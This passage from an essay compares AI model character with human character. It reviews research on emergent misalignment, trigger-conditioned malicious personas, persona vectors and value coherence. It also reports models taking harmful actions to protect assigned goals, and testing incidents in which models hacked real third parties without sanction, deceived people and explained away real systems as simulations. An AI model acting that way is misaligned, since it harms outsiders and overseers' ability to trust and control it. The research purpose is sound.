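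*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) proposes a simpler explanation, that training on bad code wears away the good behaviour developers had trained into the model and lets older tendencies return, rather than selecting a villainous character. Giordani compared three versions of one Qwen model: the original, a version trained to follow instructions safely, and that safe version after further training on insecure code. In one test, the original and the insecure-code version gave similar probabilities to an answer expressing a wish to kill dangerous humans, both much higher than the safe version did.

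The main evidence against eroded restraint as a full explanation comes from a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before training on wrong answers, it scored 7 per cent on the misalignment test because it behaved badly in a few narrow areas. Afterwards, it was broadly misaligned to about the same degree as the ordinary version, though it had much less restraint to lose. It had still learned to be a helpful assistant, so some erosion is still possible.

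Erosion also needs an extra step to explain the teaching control. Giordani found that training on flawed code pushed the network's parameters in different and often opposite directions depending on whether the request mentioned teaching, even when the code was identical. This suggests that training responds to the apparent purpose of an answer, as the selection view predicts. Most likely both erosion and selection happen, since Vetter and colleagues found that bad training strengthened features for deception and manipulation while weakening those for safety and for being an assistant. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the damage was uneven across test questions, and that the model's activity before the narrow training partly predicted where the damage would appear.

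Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, argue that training changes a hidden variable, one internal setting that influences many kinds of answer. If so, examples that display a character should have broader effects than examples that merely contain mistakes. Su and colleagues generated answers to questions about health, careers and cars in the voice of an evil, flattering or fabricating assistant. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on these answers and trained other copies on ordinary wrong advice.

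The evil answers produced much more misalignment than the wrong advice, which produced almost none. They also left scores on a general knowledge test nearly unchanged, while wrong advice lowered them. Training in one subject spread all three traits to the others, though evil spread less strongly than flattery and fabrication. The gap in misalignment between evil answers and wrong advice is less informative than it looks, because an openly malicious answer about cars already demonstrates malice, which a model can easily extend to health. Wrong advice also had oddly little effect here, given how much it had in GPT-4o. This could be because these models are much smaller or because details of the training differed. The knowledge scores are more useful, because they show that a model can take on a bad character without becoming generally confused.

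### Misconduct that waits for its setting

Su and colleagues also trained models on 500 malicious answers to questions that began with a trigger word or phrase, and 500 harmless answers to questions without it. The models then showed the bad character mainly when the trigger was present. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar effect without planting a trigger. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes containing something poisonous, while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions or when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but it gave them 8.7 per cent of the time when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

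Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar result. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. The rate rose to 25 per cent when the model was instructed to write its answers as Python text. With the same instruction, a model trained on a mixture with only 20 per cent insecure code had a rate of 22.3 per cent.

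Wang and colleagues reduced the misalignment that insecure code had caused in GPT-4o to 0.1 per cent with only about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues' results cast doubt on this apparent cure. They gave their models up to 10,000 examples of good conduct after the insecure code, and the models still misbehaved when a question resembled a coding task. Training on flawed code for teaching, which had served as a control, also led GPT-4.1, a model related to GPT-4o, to give misaligned answers when the test question mentioned an educational purpose.

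None of the three simple answers fits this well. The misconduct was much broader than anything in the training examples, so it wasn't a separate habit of writing bad code or bad recipes. But the model did not have the same character in every setting. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas". This resembles Dewey's "pigeon-hole" minds, whose standards vary with the setting, and Bouton's rats, whose habit weakened in a new chamber but did not disappear. A test of a model's character can therefore miss much if all its questions come from one kind of setting.

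### Finding a character inside the network

To measure character directly, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025. These are directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to traits such as evil, flattery or making things up. The method needs only a description of the trait in words, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Researchers can add a multiple of the vector to the model's activity to strengthen the trait, or subtract it to weaken the trait. They can also check whether a proposed training example would push the model along the vector, and remove the example before training.

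Marks and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues' finding that the same vectors are active whether a trait comes from training, instructions or examples in the conversation. We would have no reason to expect this if training built each trait from scratch. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adds that the vectors form during pretraining, with most of the change coming early.

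In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for where the helpful assistant lies among the characters a model can play. They had three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and swarm. For each role, each model gave 1,200 answers, to 240 questions under five instructions, and the researchers averaged the network's activity over the answers that fitted the role. They then calculated the directions along which these averages differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, and the model's normal assistant character lay near the consultants' end.

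Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between a model's average activity as the normal assistant and its average activity in the other roles. To test whether assistant training had created this axis, they took two models without that training and pushed their activity along it. The models then more often continued phrases such as "My job is to" as a therapist or consultant would, and less often described a religious purpose. So the Assistant seems to have developed from helpful human characters that the models had already learned.

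Training holds a model only loosely to this character. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the assistant's end of the axis while helping with code, but moved away from it when the user was emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own awareness. The user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but little of the change from one answer to the next. The models apparently responded to each message more than they drifted steadily out of character.

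Leaving the assistant's end does not always lead to bad conduct, since an angel and a demon are about equally far from it. But it makes bad conduct more likely. Lu and colleagues tested instructions to adopt a character who would comply with harmful requests. These raised the rate of harmful answers from between 0.5 and 4.5 per cent to between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent. As a remedy, they stopped the activity from falling below a minimum on the axis:

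h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the network's activity at one layer, v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activity's position along it, and τ is the minimum position allowed. If v has length 1 and τ is 5, activity at position 3 moves up to 5 and activity at position 7 stays where it is. In Qwen and Llama, this limit reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. It makes the model more consistent over time, but engineers impose it from outside, like the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast, and the model would drift again if they removed it.

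### Training a character on purpose

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, tried to give models a character that would last without such a limit. They wrote a short constitution for each of 11 characters, including a humorous, a loving, a sarcastic and a deliberately harmful one. Each constitution had about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". They used three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

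In the first stage, a larger model read the constitution and answered questions in character, while the small model answered the same questions without it. Training then made the small model more likely to give the larger model's answers and less likely to give its own original ones. In the next stage, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its character, some in the form of an encyclopedia entry about itself, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues then trained it on all of this text.

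Maiya and colleagues measured the effect of training by the models' choices, because a model's description of its own personality is a poor predictor of its behavior. They told the model to adopt one of two traits, picked at random from about 150, without revealing which. A second model judged from the answer which trait it had adopted. After 25,000 such choices, they ranked the traits by the method chess federations use to rank players. The three models' rankings correlated at 0.44 on average before training and at 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. Traits opposed to the constitution also fell in the rankings, although it listed only the traits the researchers wanted, and this would not have to happen if the traits were separate habits.

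Maiya and colleagues also told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. Models that had only been instructed to adopt a character often went back to sounding like a standard assistant, while the trained models usually kept the new character. In a harder test, the untrained version of a model wrote the first answer in a conversation and the trained version wrote the second. A program identifying the character from the second answer scored 0.95 out of 1 for Llama, compared with 0.79 after only the first stage of training. Writing about its own character and talking with a copy of itself seems to have made the model's character more stable. However, the judges in these experiments were mostly other models, and human judges might have been harder to satisfy.

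Cognitive behavioural therapy relies on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a few core beliefs about oneself organise how a person reacts, what she notices, how she explains events and whether she tries. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) generated brief first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from six such beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and their opposites. They trained ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on about 343 reactions for each belief. By "belief" they mean only a pattern of responses, and they make no claim about experience.

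The models then answered a questionnaire about 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. Although the training had covered only immediate reactions, the models also became more likely to choose the trained belief's reply to questions about general rules for living, coping, memory and the causes of events. Before training, the models chose a given belief's replies 16.7 per cent of the time on average, and training raised this by between 14 and 24 percentage points.

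A general turn toward gloom or cheerfulness doesn't explain the shift. Among replies with the same positive or negative tone as the training, about half expressed the trained belief, when one-third would be expected by chance. The exception was training on the belief in being unlovable, which raised the choice of "worthless" replies even more than that of "unlovable" ones. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not produce the shift. Presenting the sentences as another person's thoughts, or as examples on a therapy worksheet, weakened the shift but did not remove it.

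The most striking change was in how the models answered factual questions, although their training had contained none. Models trained to react as if they were incapable chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, on questions that both answered correctly when that option was not offered. On the questions from the 2025 experiment, at most 0.1 per cent of the trained models' answers were misaligned, compared with 8.9 to 17.4 per cent for models already known to show emergent misalignment.

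This is the clearest case of linked dispositions, because a theory about people predicted the links in advance. It also supports selection over building, because describing the belief in an instruction, without any training, changed behaviour similarly in 14 of 16 comparisons. The theory did not fit completely. The effect weakened when the models had a different role, and it depended little on the situation, whereas Joan might feel incapable at work but capable in a kitchen.

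### Claude's constitution and Aristotle's training

Anthropic trains its Claude models with a written constitution. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* traces the method to December 2022, when the constitution was a plain list of principles. A model used them to criticise and revise its own answers, and to judge which of two answers was better. The list Anthropic published in May 2023 drew on sources including the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. In 2024, the company added a separate training stage for character traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness.

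The much longer constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 gives reasons for most of its guidance. Anthropic writes that it hopes Claude will examine the values described there and come to endorse them as its own. It also argues that values instilled by training can still be Claude's own, because everyone's character comes from somewhere. Marks and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, describe the document as partly an attempt to create a new kind of character for training to draw out, since fiction offers few good models of an AI that is comfortable with being switched off.

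This training partly resembles Aristotle's account of how people acquire character. A company takes the role of parents and legislators, and the model practises on thousands of examples until it gives good answers readily. Aristotle also thought that the same act can come from different characters, and Marks and colleagues make a similar point about training. Praising a child for bullying teaches her to bully, they argue, but praising her for playing a bully in a school play teaches her to act. Developers apply this by adding a line to the training request that permits the bad behaviour, so that the behaviour no longer implies a bad character. Dubiński and colleagues found that this prevents misconduct on ordinary questions, but that the added line, or even a harmless one like it, can later trigger it.

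Language models differ from the people Aristotle describes mainly in how much words can change their conduct without practice. Aristotle relied mainly on practice, and thought that argument helps only those who already have decent habits. In a 2023 experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although it had seen no examples of this in training. A constitution can therefore shape conduct partly by describing it. Another difference is that nothing in the training clearly corresponds to coming to enjoy good conduct, as Aristotle's temperate person does.

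Claude might say that it endorses its constitution, but the same training could have produced both the statement and the values. If so, Claude would resemble the obedient woman who was grateful for her upbringing. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that such an endorsement is weak evidence that it got the values right. Frankfurt would ask only whether the woman really holds her attitude, and even that is hard to determine for a language model.

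### Is the character only a role?

Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a language model is best regarded as playing roles. They illustrated this with a guessing game in which the model is asked to think of an object and the user asks questions to identify it. The model need not have settled on any object. If the user has it generate the final answer several times from the same point in the game, it may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier replies. On this view, a model that writes "I care about honesty" is continuing the part of a character who cares about honesty, and there may be nobody playing the part who cares about anything.

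Maiya and colleagues' models kept their character when told to stop role-playing. The researchers acknowledge that this tests whether the assistant is playing a further role, such as a pirate. It can't show whether the underlying network is playing the assistant. Marks and colleagues describe several possibilities for what that network might be. At one extreme, it is an alien agent that plays the Assistant and could stop. At the other, it resembles an operating system, which runs the character and has no goals of its own. In between, training might have produced a simple *router* that picks which character should appear.

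The router would be a central chooser. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to be well informed but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to answer as Alice in general and switch to Bob when those Olympics come up. The system would then deceive its users even though neither character lied.

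Evidence about these possibilities is thin. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem without the usual markers of a conversation, the model continued the text as if it were part of a computer file. This counts somewhat against a hidden agent, which might be expected to pursue its goals there too. In another test, a user's message offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless task if a coin landed heads and a harmful one if it landed tails, and broke off just before the result. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the test, it favoured whichever side led to the task it preferred, while the model before assistant training was close to even. This counts against a purely neutral operating system, because the Assistant's preferences affected text that was not in the Assistant's voice. Marks and colleagues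 point out, however, that the Assistant's traits might simply have leaked into the model's other writing.

If the character is more than a role, it is still unclear what "I" refers to when a model writes it. It could be the parameters, which thousands of conversations use at once, a single conversation, or the character that appears in all of them. *The Artificial Self* (2026), by Raymond Douglas and colleagues, examines these alternatives. In one experiment, they gave models an identity and had them rate switching to another. A follow-up, *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, used identities that contradicted themselves and found that models could keep preferring them even when offered a coherent one. The pattern was weaker but still present in more capable models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

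A stable preference for an identity is therefore poor evidence of a unified self. Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, proposes a stricter standard, close to Korsgaard's governing standpoint. A self-conscious agent must keep its commitments over time, detect conflicts among them and revise them in light of reasons. A model that keeps a self-contradictory identity with no sign of conflict meets the first condition but fails the second, which Joan meets when she notices, while holding the glass, that she had resolved not to drink.

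## Tests of whether language models' values and conduct cohere

A model that has a self-contradictory identity might still make orderly choices, so researchers also test what models choose and do. An agent's preferences are coherent if they fit a single ranking, with no cycle like the one that cost Joan three pence. Whether capable agents must become coherent is disputed, but experimenters can measure how coherent a particular model's preferences are.

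### Fitting one ranking to many choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. A model saw two descriptions at a time and had to answer "A" or "B". The order of the options can affect the answer, so the researchers put each question both ways round and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then fitted a utility function in which every outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

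P(x over y) = Φ[(μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two outcomes' averages into a probability. If x's average is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time. If both variances are 2, the figure falls to 69 per cent. When a model's choices don't follow a common ranking, no set of averages and variances predicts them well.

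As models got larger, the fit improved and preference cycles became rarer. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples contained a cycle, compared with 25 per cent if each choice were made by tossing a coin. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. When a question allowed a free answer, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60 per cent of the time, so the ranking also predicted some answers outside the forced choices.

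Part of the result comes from forcing the model to choose. Joan might have no preference between an evening with her choir and an evening with her friend, but a form that accepts only A or B would record one. Mazeika and colleagues treat confident answers that stay the same when the question is reworded as a sign that a model's preferences are complete. But a model with no preference could also give such answers if it had a fixed way of breaking ties.

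An agent can have an orderly ranking that it would not endorse. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny any such preference when asked directly. An orderly ranking at one moment also does not guarantee consistency over time. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after one to 60 months, and GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, like Joan's in Ainslie's theory. One option was always an immediate payment, so the experiment could not show whether GPT-4o would reverse a preference as two future rewards came nearer. GPT-4o may also have learned the curve from the way people write about money.

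### Improving one option step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that a ranking fitted to a fixed list may not extend to new cases. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write better and worse versions of each, forming ladders of seven graded outcomes. A ladder might run from receiving a generator that barely works to receiving an excellent one. People and another model checked the ladders, and 100 remained. The researchers then paired each of the seven outcomes with the same 30 comparison statements and ran 20 trials per pair, ten in each order.

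If a model prefers a mediocre generator to some other outcome, it should also prefer an excellent generator to that outcome. The main measure, strict monotonicity, therefore requires that

p<sub>1</sub> ≤ p<sub>2</sub> ≤ … ≤ p<sub>7</sub>

where p is the share of trials in which the model chose the ladder's outcome, from the worst version to the best. Suppose it chose the seven generators in 2, 4, 7, 10, 13, 15 and 18 of the 20 trials. This curve passes. If it had chosen the fifth generator in 9 trials instead of 13, the curve would fail, because it chose the worse fourth one in 10. Each model produced 3,000 curves, and its score is the percentage that pass.

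| Model | Passing curves, reasoning off | Passing curves, reasoning on | Curves with a clear trend, off | Curves with a clear trend, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
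| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Larger models were not consistently more coherent here. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 whether reasoning was on or off, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model without a reasoning mode, scored 60.0 per cent. However, developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, so the models differ in more than size. A version of GLM-4.5 with no assistant training passed on only 10.1 per cent of its curves, which suggests that assistant training makes a model's preferences much more coherent.

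The measure is demanding because a single small dip makes the whole curve fail. On average, the best-fitting steadily rising or falling curve accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in a model's choices, so most failures were confined to small parts of the curve. When the models chose directly between two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97 per cent of the time. They could tell which generator was better, but did not always act on this when choosing between a generator and something else.

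The measure is also lenient in one respect, because a flat curve passes. A flat curve can be sensible, as when a model always prefers a peace treaty to a generator, however good the generator. But a model that ignored the quality of generators would pass too. For all six models in the table, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a statistically clear trend, so some of the gain in strict monotonicity may come from flatter curves rather than from a better ability to tell better options from worse ones.

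A dip could also reflect a missing preference rather than a contradictory one. If Joan has no preference between her choir and her friend, she might choose the choir today and her friend tomorrow, even though tomorrow's choir evening comes with a better seat. Ajayi and colleagues would count this as preferring her friend to the better choir evening. On Thornley's view of incomplete preferences, she has picked one without preferring it. She would still be hard to predict, and Ajayi and colleagues value coherence because people can't trust an agent if its choices in one case don't help them predict its choices in the next.

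### What the gain from reasoning means

GPT-5.4 Nano's trained tendencies apparently fitted together much better when it wrote out its reasoning before answering than when it answered at once, even though turning reasoning on does not retrain a model. This counts against any account on which training alone puts the drives in order and deliberation adds nothing. It fits Dewey's account, on which people reconcile their habits by imagining how each course of action would go. The result does not require a central chooser, because the same network produces both the reasoning and the answer, and developers use rewards to train that network to reason.

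Ajayi and colleagues suggest that reasoning only uses an order that already exists. Their evidence is that the gains were smallest on the topics where models were least coherent, such as religion and personal freedom. This evidence is weak, because only one ladder concerned religion and only three concerned personal freedom. Among the GPT-5.4 models, the least coherent one gained the most. Reasoning also does not always help, since GLM-4.5-Hybrid became less consistent with it turned on.

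### When two values conflict

Each ladder changes one thing at a time, whereas Joan's difficulty at the party is that two things she cares about conflict. Some of a model's conflicts come from its instructions. Several companies train their models with a specification, which serves the same purpose as Claude's constitution. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where the principles in these specifications clash. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, paired them at random, and had models write requests in which the two values conflicted. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its computing costs.

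Twelve models from four companies answered more than 300,000 of these requests. An automated judge scored every answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the models diverged widely on more than 70,000 requests. The researchers then compared five OpenAI models' answers with OpenAI's published specification. All five fell short of it in 0.7 per cent of the cases where they largely agreed with one another, and in 9.7 per cent of the cases where they disagreed most. Sometimes no answer could comply because the specification's principles conflicted. For a risky research question, for example, a principle of assuming good intentions favoured answering, while a safety principle favoured refusing.

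This is Dewey's explanation of divided habits applied to language models, whose trainers make conflicting demands. But the experiment compares different models, so disagreement between them doesn't show that any one model is inconsistent. The exact rates are also uncertain, because the three models that judged compliance agreed with each other only about 70 per cent of the time.

### Priorities that change with the setting

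The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged ten basic human values in a circle, with opposed values on opposite sides, such as security and self-direction, or power and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) turned 12 opposed pairs into 36 scenarios and 1,440 questions for ten models. They also gave the models a standard questionnaire that describes people with various values without putting those values in conflict.

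All ten models gave tradition and benevolence toward people close by higher relative priority in the scenarios than in the questionnaire, and eight gave universalism lower priority. When the prompt demanded an immediate, binding choice, all ten gave security higher priority and pleasure lower priority. A model's answers to a general questionnaire are therefore a poor guide to how it will settle a particular dispute. But most models' priorities shifted in the same direction, so the changes were not random.

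Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to argue as people with a stake in the dispute, such as a security official or a civil rights activist. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the model favoured the value most when arguing for it, less when neutral and least when arguing against it. This is weak evidence about the assistant's own values, since a model can argue for a position without holding it. The results for self-direction and universalism are more informative, because all ten models' assessments of these values stayed neutral or favourable on average even when a prompt invited criticism. The models readily criticised power and pleasure. GPT-4o both wrote the questions from the researchers' templates and scored the answers, which is a reason for caution about all these results.

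### A shared scale inside the network

Ainslie and Monterosso argued that competing incentives must share a currency. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, looked for something like one inside five language models. They wrote requests that set two of ten values against each other, such as a request for help removing a wasp nest without a professional, where helpfulness conflicts with avoiding harm. Another model judged which value each answer had preserved better. Che and Wu then tried to predict this from the network's activity with a simple formula:

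m<sub>ij</sub> = (λ<sub>i</sub> − λ<sub>j</sub>) z

Here λ is a fixed number for each value, z is the position of the network's activity along one shared direction, and m is the predicted advantage of value i over value j. Suppose λ is 3 for honesty, 2 for privacy and 1 for helpfulness. If z is 2, honesty beats privacy by 2, privacy beats helpfulness by 2, and honesty beats helpfulness by 4. The formula can't produce a cycle at any one value of z. But if another request moves z to −1, the order reverses, so the shared scale does not give the model fixed priorities.

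Che and Wu tested whether numbers learned from some pairs of values would predict judgements about others. They left out all the judgements about one pair, worked out its formula from the remaining pairs, and measured how often the formula ranked a randomly chosen answer that broke the stated priority above one that kept it. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The five models' averages ran from 0.69 to 0.81. Predictions were better when the pair included helpfulness or autonomy than when both values were protective, such as honesty and privacy. The shared direction seems mainly to separate doing what the user wants from protecting someone, and is less informative about how the model weighs one kind of protection against another.

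In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers also pushed the activity along directions they had built this way. The answers shifted as intended for all eight pairs tested, by an average of 42.8 points in the judge's scoring, compared with 3.2 for random directions and 59.0 for directions fitted to the pair itself. So the scale probably affects what the model does and is not just a by-product of it. These models have a partial common currency, which may be why their choices look orderly in some conflicts and erratic in others.

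### Harm done to protect a goal

The hardest conflicts set an assigned goal against a harmful way of keeping it. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, built 252 of these from 14 goals and 18 harms and gave them to an older open model, Qwen2.5-32B. In separate questions, the model compared goals with goals and harms with harms, which placed each on a scale of importance or severity. A weighted sum then predicted how it would choose:

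preference for the harmful act ≈ a + b × (importance of goal) − c × (severity of harm)

This explained about 56 per cent of the variation in conflicts that the researchers had held back. Goals alone explained 23 per cent and harms alone 30 per cent. Allowing a goal's effect to depend on which harm it faced improved the prediction only slightly. The result resembles the vector model that Katsafanas finds in Nietzsche, in which two forces add up and there is no separate chooser. But a sum can describe the network's choices even if the network makes them in some other way, and much of the variation came from particular goals and harms that the two scales missed.

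Jaipersaud and Creager next tested whether the model acted on its choices. The model answered with a single letter and then had to call one of two simulated tools. In trials where the researchers inserted the letter themselves, the model carried out the harmful act about 98 per cent of the time when the letter stood for that act, and about 3 per cent of the time when it stood for refusal. The model therefore largely followed a choice it had not made.

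Preference and conduct matched less closely in richer settings. When 94 of the conflicts were set in short stories, the model chose harm in 48 per cent of cases if it described its next step in a sentence, and in 74 per cent if it had to issue a command to a tool. In a simulated mailbox, the rate was 45 per cent when the model was told that only the harmful act would save the goal, 25 per cent when it had to work this out, and 3 per cent when it also had to find the relevant messages. In 84 per cent of the runs in that last condition, the model reached neither the harmful act nor a refusal, so the low rate does not show that it was unwilling to do harm.

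### Systematic and scattered errors

A model that behaves badly may be pursuing the wrong aim steadily, or it may have no steady aim. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two by giving a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and dividing its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a mean squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 half the time has the same error, all from variance. If a model answers 10 and 14 equally often, its error is 8, half from bias and half from variance.

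Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variation between attempts. Hard questions take longer, but the pattern remained when the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same science question or programming task. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more consistent, and perhaps less, on the hardest ones.

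This seems to contradict the finding that reasoning made the GPT-5.4 models more coherent, but an attempt may run unusually long because the model is struggling. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, scatter fell slightly in all of them except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it further, though an agent acting in the world can rarely undo an action and try again.

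They conclude that failures of advanced AI will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also caution, with good reason, that their tasks had clear right answers, and that systematic error could come to dominate if developers reward the wrong thing in training. The argument has another gap, because a model whose results vary across repeated attempts may still be very persistent within one attempt, just as a person who would have chosen differently on another day may still see today's choice through.

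### Attacks during security tests

Persistence of this kind appeared in the summer of 2026, when models attacked real targets during tests of their hacking skills. One case involved Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI. AISI tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the models took 19 actions in attempts to hack third parties, some of which involved deceiving people. AISI could not at first say when the agent had understood that its actions were real.

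In October AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 pursued an attack nobody had sanctioned. In September AISI had reported that another company's model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Anthropic had found four similar incidents in its own testing. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. AISI, by contrast, had connected its agents on purpose, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and the models pursued no goal except the exercise they had been given. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) presented the first three incidents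 as closer to operational failures than to bad conduct, because the models kept calling the internet a simulation in their written reasoning.

In a longer assessment published in September, Anthropic said it should not have drawn strong conclusions about what the models believed from what they wrote. Its investigators had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same computer output without the history of the task, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The investigators also edited the evidence and restarted the model from points in the original record. Clearer signs that the setting was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. At several points it had remarked that its next step would work whether the setting was real or simulated. When questioned further,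 it sometimes acknowledged that its actions might have real consequences, and it was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

Anthropic calls the first fault *biased reasoning*, reading evidence in whatever way lets the task continue. The second is *recklessness*, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Other models showed these faults differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, and clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to continue. An unreleased research model stopped as soon as it realised that the internet was real. But when the investigators restarted it from earlier points, it usually carried on, so its good conduct may have been luck, an example of the scatter that Hägele and colleagues measured.

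In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time, and only after writing, correctly, that the setting was simulated. Anthropic has an interest in how these incidents look, and it has given METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access to investigate them independently.

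### Is this weakness of will?

A weak-willed person acts against her own judgement of what is best, as Joan does when she breaks her resolution. Mythos 5 attacked while it had a task to finish, and under later questioning it sometimes admitted that its actions might have real consequences. Anthropic also mentions a case closer to Joan's, in which an earlier judgement had little effect on a later action. Claude Fable 5 had described price-fixing as unethical, yet it found reasons to fix prices in a simulated business.

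The comparison fails first because Joan made a resolution before the party and knows as she drinks that she is breaking it. Mythos 5's admissions were answers to follow-up questions, not a resolution it had made before the task. To show weakness of will in the strict sense, researchers would need to find a single run in which the model concludes that it should not attack and then attacks. The edited runs of Mythos 5 come closest, because the model acknowledged possible harm and went on. But it could acknowledge that an attack might do harm without deciding against it.

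Mythos 5's reasoning also looks more like self-deception than weakness of will. Joan can be weak-willed without persuading herself that the glass holds grape juice, but the model repeatedly wrote that real systems were simulated, much as Othello, in Katsafanas's example, finds proof of whatever his jealousy suggests. Even self-deception may be the wrong description, because a self-deceived person is usually thought to know the truth at some level, and the model may not have known it. Anthropic's measurements of the network's activity only weakly suggest that Mythos 5's statements differed from its internal state.

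Ainslie's explanation of Joan's lapse doesn't transfer easily either. Her preference reverses because the wine gets closer. Anthropic's summary of the incidents gives no sign that attacking became more attractive as the end of the task approached, though investigators could check by restarting a model at different distances from it. A simpler explanation is that training built a strong tendency to finish tasks and a separate tendency to give sound answers to moral questions, and that the second is mostly active when somebody asks such a question. The model would then be more like Dewey's people with "pigeon-hole" minds than like a drinker who struggles against temptation and gives in.

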